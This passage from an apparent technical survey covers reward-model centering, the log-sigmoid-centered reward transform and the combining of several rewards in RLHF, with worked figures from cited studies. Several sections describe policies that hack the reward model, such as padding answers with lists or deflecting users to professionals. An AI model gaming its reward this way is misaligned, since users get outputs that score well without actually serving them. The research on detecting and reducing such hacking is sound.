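Two numbers describe a pair of scores, the midpoint $m$ and the gap $d$:

$$m=\frac{r_c+r_r}{2},\qquad d=r_c-r_r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r_c=m+\frac d2,\quad r_r=m-\frac d2.$$

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on $d$. The squared sum is

$$(r_c+r_r)^2=4m^2,$$

which depends only on $m$. A model that could choose the two numbers freely would set $m$ to zero and $d$ to whatever best fits the annotators' choices, and the penalty would cost it nothing.

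Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, penalized the square of each score instead, to improve generalization and stabilize training. For a pair, the squares add up to

$$r_c^2+r_r^2=2m^2+\frac{d^2}{2}.$$

This also pulls the midpoint to zero, but it penalizes the gap between the two scores too. The table shows both penalties, before they are multiplied by any coefficient, for the two Reddit summaries that scored 2.87 and 1.35.

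| Scores | Midpoint | Gap | Bradley-Terry loss | Squared sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87 and 1.35 | 2.11 | 1.52 | 0.20 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| 0.76 and −0.76 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.16 |
| 0.38 and −0.38 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.29 |

Centering the pair reduces the squared sum to zero and removes most of the sum of squares. Halving the gap then lowers the sum of squares further and leaves the squared sum at zero, but it makes the scores fit the annotator's choice less well.

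With a coefficient of 0.01, the squared sum adds 0.18 to the loss on the original pair, almost as much as the Bradley-Terry loss. The slope of this term with respect to each score shrinks as the midpoint approaches zero, from 0.084 at a midpoint of 2.11 to 0.008 at 0.2, so training corrects large offsets much faster than small ones.

The squared-score penalty's effect on the gap is easy to calculate for a model that can fit each pair separately. Dai and colleagues averaged over responses, which makes the penalty $\mu(m^2+d^2/4)$ per pair. If a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response, the loss is lowest where

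$$\sigma(d)+\frac{\mu d}{2}=p.$$

With $\mu=0.01$, a score gap that should be 1 shrinks to 0.98, a gap of 2 to 1.91, and a gap of 3 to 2.73. Smaller gaps raise the effective KL coefficient. At $\beta=0.05$, the coefficient that would have the same effect with unpenalized scores is 0.051 for the gap of 1 and 0.055 for the gap of 3.

The effect is much larger when a pair has only one label, as most do. With $\mu=0$, a model that memorizes such data would widen the gap without limit, but with $\mu=0.01$ the optimal gap is 3.9.

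Dai and colleagues trained their models in three rounds, with $\mu=0$ in the first and 0.01 in the other two. Each round also used new preference data, so comparing the rounds can't show what the penalty contributed.

### Why the pairwise penalty can still change the gaps

A real reward model can't set a midpoint and a gap separately for every pair, because the same weights produce all its scores. Suppose that citing a source raises a response's score by $w$. When only one response in a pair cites a source, $w$ affects the gap. When both do, $w$ raises the midpoint instead, which the squared sum penalizes.

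Subtracting a constant from all scores only partly solves the problem, because pairs where neither response cites a source then have negative midpoints. Which case applies usually can't be inferred from the prompt. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering $w$, but this also narrows the score gap in pairs where only one response cites a source. If another feature favors the response without a source, the ranking can flip. So a penalty that mathematically leaves each gap unchanged can still affect both the scale of the scores and their accuracy.

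A second problem arises when a dataset compares more than two responses to a prompt. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 average zero, but the three pairs have midpoints of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so two of them incur a penalty. For $K$ responses with every pair compared,

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i+r_j)^2=(K-2)\sum_i r_i^2+\Bigl(\sum_i r_i\Bigr)^2.$$

The first term on the right is zero for two responses. For four, it is twice the sum of the squared scores, so the pairwise penalty shrinks the gaps between scores, as Dai and colleagues' penalty does.

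### Centering a whole batch

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses scores that grow too large. The final layer of its reward models computes $r=W\cdot h$ from the last token's vector $h$. The length of $W$ stayed close to 1 in training, so the models widened the gaps between chosen and rejected scores by changing $h$. The distance between the vectors of chosen and rejected responses kept growing over a single pass through the data, and grew much more for some pairs than for others.

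Hong and colleagues argue that this makes a reward model overconfident on its training data and unreliable on other data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the same failure, in which predicted preference probabilities converge to 1. It uses a different training objective, whose optimum is at a finite gap.

The remedy that Hong and colleagues propose is batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization (BSR). It adds $\lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}}$ to the Bradley-Terry loss. For a batch $B$ of pairs,

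$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSR}}=\Biggl(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}(r_{i,c}+r_{i,r})\Biggr)^{2}=\Biggl(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}m_i\Biggr)^{2}.$$

As written, this penalizes only the average midpoint, so BSR would do little more than set one constant for the whole dataset. Two pairs with midpoints of 5 and −5 would together add no penalty, whereas the pairwise squared sum would add a penalty of 100 for each, before multiplying by the coefficient.

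The paper's explanation describes something stronger than the formula above. In the explanation, the gradient for each response is proportional to that response's own score, as it would be for a mean of squared scores, whereas the formula gives every response in the batch the same gradient. Only the mean of squares would hold back extreme scores in both directions, as Hong and colleagues intend. Their experiments therefore don't show whether centering the batch average would be enough.

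In the first experiments, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the source of true preferences. They trained reward models of 1B to 3B parameters on 51,200 pairs of responses by 17 language models, then tested them on new prompts, on responses by four other language models, and on both at once. The models trained with BSR agreed most with ArmoRM in every test.

They also tried adding $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log\sigma(-r_r)$ to the loss, which pushes chosen responses above zero and rejected ones below it. For a given gap between the two scores, this term is lowest when their midpoint is zero, so it centers each pair, but it also widens the gap. Models trained with this term were consistently less accurate than those trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. This suggests that BSR helped by restraining the size of the scores, and that a zero midpoint does little for accuracy.

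A larger experiment used an 8B model and about 80,000 pairs. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer when the style favors the worse one (hard), when the styles match (normal), and when the style favors the better one (easy).

| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
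| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Another team, Skywork, released the checkpoint in the first row, so it may differ from the other three in more than the penalty. The trend among those three doesn't depend on it. As $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, accuracy increases by 7.8 points on hard pairs and falls by 5.5 points on easy ones, while overall accuracy barely changes. The models seem to rely less on style, both when it is misleading and when it is helpful. Shrinking every score by the same factor wouldn't reorder any pair, so the penalty must have changed which features the models use.

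Hong and colleagues consider this a good trade-off because earlier research on RM-Bench found that hard accuracy best predicts a trained policy's performance, while easy accuracy barely predicts it.

### From the reward model to the policy

Hong and colleagues tested the reward models by training policies with RLOO, which subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. Any offset $C(x)$ cancels, as in GRPO, so any effect BSR had on these policies came from changes in the rankings and the gaps between scores.

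They first trained a 1.5B policy against 3B reward models and used ArmoRM to measure true quality. With the plain reward model, the ArmoRM score stalled in the second half of training, although the reward the policy was trained on kept rising. With BSR, both kept rising. The two runs covered similar ranges of KL divergence, up to roughly 15 to 17 nats, so a stronger effective KL penalty probably doesn't explain the difference.

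They then trained another 1.5B policy with the 8B reward models, choosing $\lambda=0.001$. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 9.0% with BSR and 8.4% with the Skywork checkpoint. The 7% gain the paper reports is relative, and the absolute difference of 0.6 points is within sampling error for 805 prompts. The change in length is much clearer. The average fell from 2,180 characters to 1,337, which is consistent with a reward model that rewards style less.

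### Does the pairwise penalty improve accuracy?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the pairwise penalty in *BaseReward*, while looking for the best recipe for a reward model that judges answers about images as well as text. Accuracy declined on several measures as they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1, so they left the penalty out of their default recipe.

This is the result we would expect from the shared-parameter argument, but Hong and colleagues found that overall accuracy stayed flat. The two results don't contradict each other, because the data, benchmarks and penalties differ. The largest coefficient in *BaseReward* was ten times theirs, and its pairwise penalty constrains every prompt, whereas BSR, as written, constrains only the batch.

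The benchmarks in *BaseReward* check only which response in a pair scores higher. They can measure any loss of accuracy from the penalty, but not any benefit of a common zero, because the zero doesn't affect the order of a pair. *BaseReward* also averages the scores of two reward models trained without the penalty. The combination scored 82.6% across three image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 81.0% for the better of the two models, which confirms that averaging scores works without centering.

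By contrast, *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) credits the pairwise penalty with separating good answers from bad ones more clearly. The paper's reward model, which scores solutions to mathematics problems, ranked 98.89% of 14,181 pairs correctly, and a histogram shows little overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect solutions. But the paper reports no reward model trained without the penalty, and its ablations remove only other parts of the method, one at a time. In a separate test, the reward model picked the correct solution 81% of the time, compared with 48% for the language model it was trained from, but that gain reflects the reward-model training as a whole.

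The claim is probably true in a narrower sense. A histogram pools scores from many prompts, so its shape depends on the midpoints as well as the gaps. Suppose the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the rejected one in every pair, so that accuracy within pairs is 100%. If the midpoints are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, a rejected response to one prompt still outscores a chosen response to another about 14% of the time, but this almost never happens if the standard deviation is 0.5.

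This kind of separation helps Di and colleagues because they clip the scores to between −3.5 and 3.5 and round them to fixed levels before using them as rewards. If all the scores for one prompt were above 3.5, every response to it would receive the same reward.

### What a learned zero means

Subtracting one mean after training does not remove the differences between prompts. The pairwise penalty can train the model to correct each prompt's scores separately so that they average close to zero, and policy training then needs no extra computation to center them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) recommends rewards that average roughly zero on every prompt because they help keep training stable across prompts.

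Training a reward model to give centered scores makes almost no difference in GRPO or RLOO. In PPO, the main benefit is that the value model doesn't have to learn the offsets. Centering matters most for steps that treat a score of 2 the same way on every prompt, such as taking the minimum over an ensemble, rounding to fixed levels, or applying a nonlinear function.

Even when the reward model learns it perfectly, the zero point lies halfway between the two responses in the preference data, so the quality it represents varies from prompt to prompt. If two weak models wrote the responses to one prompt and two strong models wrote those to another, a worse response can score 1 on the first prompt than on the second.

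Giving zero a definite meaning requires labels on individual responses. Dai and colleagues collected such labels for a second model, which scores how harmful a response is. Annotators marked each response as harmful or harmless, and the loss included the term

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(s\,C(x,y)\bigr),$$

where $C(x,y)$ is here the harm score, and $s$ is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry comparison with an imaginary response that sits exactly on the boundary and scores zero. Two harmless responses to the same prompt can then both score well below zero, whereas the squared sum would pull their midpoint back up to it.

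Centering also doesn't set the scale of the scores. *Reward Model reward value range*, a Hugging Face forum discussion, includes advice to center with a coefficient of about 0.01 and then divide the scores by a constant fitted on held-out pairs.

The model learns its offsets from the preference data, and the loss does not keep scores near zero on other kinds of prompts. Policy training also produces responses unlike those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues compared reward models that had all been trained with the same centering penalty and were nearly equally accurate on familiar data. They found that the models' rankings of a policy's responses still differed more as the policy trained.

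Before policy training, a developer can check whether scores are centered on each prompt by sampling several SFT responses per prompt and comparing the average scores. With eight responses per prompt and a standard deviation of 1 within prompts, chance alone gives these averages a standard deviation of about 0.35. If the averages vary much more than that, the typical SFT response still scores differently on different prompts, and any step that needs a common starting point will have to subtract a separate baseline for each prompt.

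## What does the log-sigmoid of a centered reward do?

The log-sigmoid is a step of this kind, because it is steep at low scores and almost flat at high ones. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt before applying the curve:

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma(z),\qquad z=r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

They call this the log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) transform. Policy training then maximizes the average of $u$ under the usual KL penalty.

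### Deriving the curve

Every increasing function of the score ranks responses in the same order, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer one function to another. Wang and colleagues choose one by first stating what the trained policy should do, which is to write what the SFT model would write, restricted to good responses. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let $G=1$ if a response is good and $G=0$ otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the SFT model's distribution over good responses is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,P(G=1\mid x,y)$.
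2. Raise the probability of being good to the power $1/\beta$, so that a developer can adjust how strongly the policy favors such responses.
3. The optimal policy for a reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. This matches the target if $u=\log P(G=1\mid x,y)$.
4. Call a response good if an annotator would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model that probability is $\sigma(z)$, so $u=\log\sigma(z)$.

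If annotators had labelled single responses as good or bad instead of comparing responses, a classifier trained on the labels would output $r$, the log-odds of "good". The right reward would then be $\log\sigma(r)$, without the reference response that the developer has to supply when using comparison data.

The target policy behaves like rejection sampling from the SFT model. At $\beta=1$, it is as if we drew responses, showed each one to an annotator next to the reference, and kept the first one the annotator preferred. At $\beta=0.05$, the acceptance probability becomes $\sigma(z)^{20}$, so 20 independent annotators would all have to prefer the response.

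Only $\beta=1$ corresponds to the stated goal of sampling good responses, and that goal is mild. If the SFT model already writes a good response 30% of the time, the target distribution's KL divergence from the SFT model is at most $-\log 0.3$, or 1.2 nats. The helpfulness experiments used coefficients from about 0.02 to 0.14, which is equivalent to requiring unanimous approval from 49 annotators down to 7. The derivation justifies the shape of the curve, but $\beta$ still has to be tuned as before.

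It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that the reward model is calibrated, so that $\sigma(z)$ is the true probability of beating the reference. The scale of the scores therefore matters, because it changes the shape of the transformed reward. Multiplying raw scores by $k$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $k$, but no choice of $\beta$ turns $\log\sigma(kz)$ into $\log\sigma(z)$. With a large $k$, the curve is nearly linear below the reference and nearly flat above it. With a small $k$, it is nearly linear over the whole range of scores, so the transform has little effect.

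Suppose annotators prefer a response to the reference 95% of the time, and the reward model correctly scores it 2.94 points higher. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.91, whitening them first reduces the gap to 1.54, which corresponds to only an 82% preference under the transform. Calibrated scores should therefore not be whitened before the transform. Miscalibrated scores need a rescaling constant like the one *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fitted on held-out comparisons.

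### The shape of the curve

Written out, the transform is

$$\log\sigma(z)=-\log(1+e^{-z}).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry training loss with its sign reversed, for a pair in which the annotator chose the policy's response over the reference. Its slope is $\sigma(-z)$, the probability that the reference would win. Using the rule for curved transforms, the effective KL coefficient is

$$\beta_{\mathrm{eff}}(z)=\frac{\beta}{\sigma(-z)}=\beta\,(1+e^{z}).$$

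| Centered reward $z$ | Probability of beating the reference | Transformed reward | Slope | Effective coefficient at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | −3.05 | 0.95 | 0.052 |
| −1 | 27% | −1.31 | 0.73 | 0.068 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.049 | 0.047 | 1.05 |

The policy trains on almost the raw reward when a response scores well below the reference. When a response scores three points above the reference, the KL penalty is about 20 times as strong relative to the reward from another point of score.

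Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their scores differ by 2.3 points, so with raw rewards at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10. With the transform, it multiplies them by $0.999/0.99$, about 1.01. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between the responses, and the reward model probably can't distinguish them reliably either. For two responses that beat the reference 1% and 10% of the time, the factor is 11 with raw rewards and 10 with the transform.

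The contrast is greater at the coefficients that people use. Two summaries of the Reddit post about falling for a friend scored 2.87 and 1.35, and at $\beta=0.05$ the raw reward multiplied the odds of the first over the second by 16 trillion. If the human-written summary, which scored −1.66, is the reference, both summaries lie on the flat part of the log-sigmoid curve. Their transformed rewards differ by only 0.037, which multiplies the odds by 2.1.

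A response's transformed reward can exceed the reference's by at most 0.69, however high the response scores. At $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy can still multiply the odds of a response that exploits the reward model over an honest one that scores the same as the reference by up to $2^{20}$, about a million, so the exploit can displace the honest response. If the honest response scores three points above the reference, the factor is at most 2.6. The transform therefore protects most on prompts where the policy can already write honest responses that score well.

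The log-sigmoid limits how high the reward can go, but not how low. A garbled response 15 points below the reference gets a reward of about −15, so extreme low scores can still disturb PPO's value model.

### Choosing the reference

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference score that represents a good response, is realistically within the policy's reach, and falls where the reward model's predictions are still meaningful.

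For harmlessness, the reference responses were variations of "I can't answer that". A refusal works well here because it is harmless whatever the question. It would be a poor reference for helpfulness, because nearly any attempt at an answer is more helpful than a refusal, so the policy would start on the flat part of the curve.

For helpfulness they used the 85th percentile of the SFT model's own scores on each prompt, which took three steps to estimate:

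1. Sample 64 responses per prompt from the SFT model, score them, and compute their mean and standard deviation.
2. Train one model to predict the mean from the prompt and another to predict the standard deviation.
3. Assume that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, and use the predicted mean plus 1.04 predicted standard deviations as the reference score.

The reference is now a number that need not be the score of any actual response. A developer can switch to the 75th percentile just by changing 1.04 to about 0.7.

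Suppose the predicted mean and standard deviation are 2 and 1.5 on one prompt, and −3 and 0.5 on another. The reference scores are then 3.56 and −2.48. A response scoring 5 on the first prompt and one scoring −1 on the second are both about 1.5 points above their references, so both get a reward of about −0.21.

If the reference is far too high, every $z$ is very negative, and the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line with slope 1 in that range. Training then behaves as it would with the raw reward, including any reward hacking. If the reference is far too low, the reward flattens before the policy has learned to answer well.

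A high percentile also keeps the slope steep in a region where the reward model may be unreliable. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared their reward model's predicted preference for the policy over the SFT model with the win rate measured by the language model DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the prediction reached about 0.8, after which the relationship weakened.

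A predicted preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score roughly 1.4 points above a typical SFT response. If the typical response is the reference, the slope of the log-sigmoid at that score is 0.2. If the reference is the 85th percentile and the standard deviation is 1, the slope is 0.41, which gives the policy about twice the incentive to move into the unreliable region. A lower reference would reduce that incentive, but it would also weaken training on responses that still need to improve.

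### Tests with a single reward

Wang and colleagues trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness on dialogue data from Anthropic, with about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons respectively. They used half of each dataset to train a reward model based on T5-base, a language model with 220M parameters, and the other half to train the policy. Both policies started from PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, fine-tuned on the preferred responses from the helpfulness data. They then trained each policy with PPO for 20,000 steps, using eight KL coefficients for each version of the helpfulness reward and six for each version of the harmlessness reward.

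Two models evaluated the results. One was T5-XXL, a much larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. A response counted as a win if its score was above the 85th percentile of SFT responses for helpfulness, or the 95th for harmlessness. The other was PaLM 2 Medium, which compared the policy's response with one from the SFT model. It compared each pair eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner.

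The transform gave higher win rates at every level of KL divergence, for both properties and under both evaluators. Because the improvement holds at every level, a stronger effective KL penalty can't explain it.

The T5-XXL measure is somewhat biased toward the transform on helpfulness, because it counts how many responses score above the 85th percentile. LSC training pushes responses above that same percentile and then mostly stops, while raw-reward training maximizes the average score. This bias probably doesn't account for the whole advantage, since Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles and PaLM 2's comparisons use no threshold.

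They also plotted the reward model's scores for pairs of policies with about the same divergence. The LSC policy's scores were more concentrated, with fewer very low and very high scores, which they interpret as less underfitting and less reward hacking.

The optimal-policy formula predicts the narrower spread. Suppose the SFT model's scores on a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reference is the 85th percentile. With the transform at $\beta=0.05$, the optimal policy scores about 2.9 points above the SFT average, at a divergence of about 4.5 nats. With the raw reward, the optimal policy reaches the same divergence at $\beta=0.33$ and scores 3.0 points above the SFT average. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.55 with the transform and still 1 with the raw reward. In this idealized case, the transform lowers the average score only slightly and produces far fewer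 bad responses and far fewer extreme ones.

A narrower spread would be a drawback if the very high scores reflected real quality. To check, Wang and colleagues grouped responses by their T5-base score and looked at each group's T5-XXL scores. The transform reduced overoptimization most among the responses with the highest T5-base scores.

Policies trained on the raw reward also tended to use two shortcuts. Those trained for helpfulness wrote lists, as Eisenstein and colleagues had found earlier, and those trained for harmlessness told users to consult a professional. Both shortcuts were much less common in policies trained on the transformed reward.

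As divergence grew, the raw-reward policy gave similar answers to different questions, so the researchers looked for the harmlessness shortcut by finding the dominant topic in its responses at about 14 nats. They then searched all the policies' responses for seven words from that topic, including "therapist", "doctor" and "police". The results show that the LSC policies avoided that shortcut, but the search would have missed a shortcut that only they used.

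The experiments also used small models from one group of researchers, and only trained models evaluated the responses. T5-XXL was trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward model, so it can reveal that model's errors but not preferences that both picked up from the annotators. PaLM 2 Medium is a more independent judge.

### Centering and bending separately

The transform subtracts a reference score from the reward and then applies a log-sigmoid. Wang and colleagues tested each step alone on the helpfulness task. Subtraction alone gave the same results as the raw reward, as the theory predicts.

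Applying the log-sigmoid to raw scores gave worse results than using the raw reward. It is equivalent to using a reference score of zero for every prompt. In the earlier example, cooking prompts average 6 and prompts in French average 0. At $\beta=0.05$, the effective coefficient for a typical response is 0.10 in French and 20 on cooking, so the policy would learn almost nothing about cooking, even if its answers were bad.

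Fu and colleagues later found that centering also consistently raised win rates with two other flattening curves, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent.

The ablation doesn't show how much the exact reference matters, because it includes no runs with a different one, such as the SFT median instead of the 85th percentile. It also doesn't vary the unit of $z$, which determines how sharply the curve bends.

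Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, use a related transform with a fixed threshold and a curve taken from economic models of diminishing returns. With their settings, a harmlessness score $r$ below zero becomes $2r$ and one above zero becomes $\log(1+r)$. They describe a fixed threshold as more scalable than a separate reference for each prompt.

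A fixed zero may have done no obvious harm there because $\log(1+r)$ flattens more slowly than the log-sigmoid. Six points above the threshold, its slope is still 0.14, while the log-sigmoid's is 0.0025. A misplaced zero therefore weakens training on a prompt but doesn't nearly stop it, as it would with the log-sigmoid. Because $\log(1+r)$ has no upper bound, though, it doesn't limit how much a policy can gain from inflated scores.

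Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the two halves of their curve separately. They added the transformed harmlessness score to an untransformed helpfulness score, trained a Gemma 2B policy, and had a larger Gemma model judge its responses against those of a policy trained on untransformed scores. A value of 0.5 means the judge favored neither policy.

| Harmlessness reward | Judged harmlessness | Judged helpfulness |
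|---|---|---|
| Doubled below zero, logarithmic above | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Unchanged below zero, logarithmic above | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Doubled below zero, unchanged above | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Removing the logarithm slightly reduced harmlessness and improved helpfulness. Without the doubling, the policy avoided answering, and helpfulness fell steeply. In this setting, then, the extra penalty on bad responses mattered more than flattening the rewards for good ones. But all three runs used the same KL coefficient, so part of the difference may come from how far each policy drifted.

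### Why equal divergence needs a smaller coefficient

Wang and colleagues wanted policies with similar KL divergence, so they chose different coefficients for raw and transformed rewards. They list values of $\alpha=\beta/(1+\beta)$, which convert to $\beta=\alpha/(1-\alpha)$.

| Task | β with raw reward | β with transformed reward | Ratio at the smallest values | Ratio at the largest values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
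| Helpfulness | 0.088 to 0.285 | 0.020 to 0.140 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Harmlessness | 0.203 to 0.471 | 0.033 to 0.285 | 6.2 | 1.6 |

The transform has a slope below 1 everywhere, so the same nominal $\beta$ constrains the policy more strongly. A developer has to lower $\beta$ to let the policy move as far. In the idealized case above, reaching a divergence of 4.5 nats required a $\beta$ of 0.05 with the transform and 0.33 without it, a ratio of nearly 7.

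The ratio grows as the coefficients shrink. If the two lists pair up in order, as the attempt to match divergences suggests, then for helpfulness the policies that moved least needed about half the raw coefficient, and those that moved furthest needed less than a quarter.

Dividing the transformed coefficient by the raw one gives a rough average slope, here 0.49 and 0.23. The curve has a slope of 0.49 almost exactly at the reference and 0.23 about 1.2 points above it. This is consistent with policies reaching higher points on the curve as the penalty weakens.

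### When the best responses matter

The argument for flattening the top of the scale is that a reward model is least trustworthy there. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports this by taking a true measure of quality, reversing the order of the best few percent of responses, and calculating how good the resulting optimal policy would be. The policy looks acceptable at a small divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows.

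Like any transform that preserves order, the log-sigmoid can't repair such an error and only weakens the incentive to exploit it. *Chasing the Tail* instead recommends making the reward model more accurate among excellent responses, and argues that ranking those correctly is enough to guide training well. If a developer succeeds at that, flattening the scores discards useful information.

The best transform also depends on how people will use the policy. Many systems sample several responses and keep the one that scores highest. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) prove in *InfAlign* that training for any such procedure amounts to ordinary RLHF with a suitably transformed reward. They first replace each score with its rank among SFT responses, scaled from 0 to 1. For a system that keeps the best of four responses, a function that rises exponentially with rank came close to the best trade-off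 between win rate and divergence, and a logarithm did worse.

The opposite case is an attacker who tries several times and keeps the most harmful response. In that case, the logarithm of the rank gave a better trade-off than the rank itself, and a function that penalizes the lowest ranks even more sharply did better still.

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) derives a transform for maximizing the best of $k$ responses. Its slope at a given score is $k\,F^{k-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score no higher, so the curve gets steeper as scores rise. With $k=4$, the slope is 0.5 at the median and 2.9 at the 90th percentile. Nearly all the incentive is therefore at high scores, where the log-sigmoid flattens. The log-sigmoid suits a policy that gets one attempt and should seldom give a bad answer.

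### Ranks instead of a reference response

The same derivation gives another transform if a response instead counts as good when it outscores a random response from the SFT model. Step 3 then gives $u=\log F_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, where $F_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the share of the SFT model's responses to the prompt that score below the given response.

Balashankar and colleagues point out that this reward recovers best-of-$N$ distillation, which trains a policy to write in one attempt what the SFT model would produce by sampling $N$ responses and keeping the best. The two match because the distribution of the best response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\,F_{\mathrm{SFT}}^{N-1}$, so setting $\beta=0.05$ corresponds to $N=21$. The reward model here compares the response with 20 fresh SFT responses, whereas with the LSC transform 20 annotators compare it with one fixed reference.

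Ranks don't depend on the zero point or the unit of the scores, so this version needs neither a reference response nor a calibrated reward model. The optimal policy for $N=21$ has a divergence of about 2.1 nats on every prompt, whereas with the LSC transform the divergence depends on how widely the scores spread on each prompt.

This method requires more sampling. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 SFT responses for each training prompt. By their error bound, this puts the estimated rank within 0.14 of the true rank with 95% probability. *BOND* (2024) also estimates ranks by counting, and found this very effective even with a limited number of samples. But counting fails at the extremes. A response that scores below all the samples gets a rank of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the code needs a floor. Responses that score above all the samples get the same reward, however much their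 scores differ.

Wang and colleagues' two predictors avoid sampling again for each new prompt, but they assume that scores are normally distributed. When Balashankar and colleagues plotted scores against ranks for ten prompts, the relationship differed from prompt to prompt. If the scores are skewed, the predicted mean plus 1.04 standard deviations may be far from the true 85th percentile.

### Using the transform with other algorithms and coefficients

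Wang and colleagues used the transform with PPO. GRPO can undo much of its effect because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 3, 4, 5 and 6 points above the reference. Their transformed rewards all lie between −0.049 and −0.002, so with PPO this prompt would have little influence compared with one where responses fall below the reference. But the group's standard deviation is only 0.018, so GRPO's advantages are −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.92, and the policy gets a full-strength update from differences that the transform had made very small. To keep the flattening, a developer can subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does.

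Well above the reference, the effective coefficient is close to $\beta e^{z}$, so dividing $\beta$ by four has the same effect there as raising the reference by 1.4 points. A very small $\beta$ can therefore act like moving the flat part of the curve to rewards the policy doesn't reach.

In an outside test, Fu and colleagues found that LSC with an 85th-percentile reference did not prevent reward hacking. Their small penalty coefficient may have contributed. They used 0.005, about a quarter of the smallest value in the original helpfulness experiments, so the effective coefficient doesn't reach 0.1 until a response scores 2.9 points above the reference. Their reward model and policy were also different, so only runs at several coefficients could show whether the smaller penalty was responsible.

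## How should several rewards be rescaled before they are added?

Developers often want a policy to be good in several respects, such as helpful and harmless, and train a reward model for each. The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,r_k(x,y).$$

The rewards' arbitrary zero points cancel, as they do in an ensemble average, but their units affect the result. The optimal policy depends on each reward through $w_k r_k/\beta$, so each has its own effective KL coefficient, $\beta/w_k$. Doubling the gaps between a reward model's scores in effect doubles its weight.

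Suppose the scores for a prompt have a standard deviation of 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. Response A scores one standard deviation higher than response B on helpfulness and three standard deviations lower on harmlessness. With equal weights, A's total is $2-1.5=0.5$ points higher, so training favors A. If the developer whitens each reward first, the difference becomes $1-3=-2$, and training favors B.

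After whitening, the ratio of two weights is the number of standard deviations of one property that the developer would give up for one standard deviation of the other. But if both reward models are calibrated, their scores already share a unit, the log-odds of preference, and whitening removes it.

After whitening, a high score on one property can still offset a low score on another. A response two standard deviations above average on helpfulness and two below on harmlessness has the same total as one that is average on both. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object to linear sums for this reason, and because improving an already satisfactory property counts as much as improving a poor one. Their curve for harmlessness addresses both problems by doubling scores below zero and flattening those above it.

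### Adding log-sigmoids as a logical "and"

Wang and colleagues extend their derivation for one reward to several. A response again counts as good on property $k$ if it would beat a reference response, which happens with probability $\sigma(z_k)$ for a centered reward of $z_k$. The policy should now sample responses that are good on every property, which makes the right reward the log-probability of that event. If the judgments on different properties are independent given the prompt and the response, their probabilities multiply:

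$$\log P(\text{all good}\mid x,y)=\log\prod_k\sigma(z_k)=\sum_k\log\sigma(z_k).$$

Suppose one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on each of two properties, and another does so with probability 0.45 on the first and 0.99 on the second. The raw scores are log-odds, and the odds multiply to 81 for both responses ($9\times9$ and $0.818\times99$), so the raw sums tie. The probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.446. With the log-sigmoid transform at $\beta=1$, the optimal policy favors the balanced response by about 1.8 to 1, relative to the SFT model's odds. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 raises this ratio to the 20th power, or about 156,000 to 1.

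The second response can gain almost nothing more on its strong property. Raising that probability from 0.99 to 1 would make up only for a drop from 0.45 to 0.446 on the weak one. Away from the extremes, a higher score on one property can still make up for a lower score on another. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.6 give the same sum of logs as 0.4 and 0.9.

### When judgments are not independent

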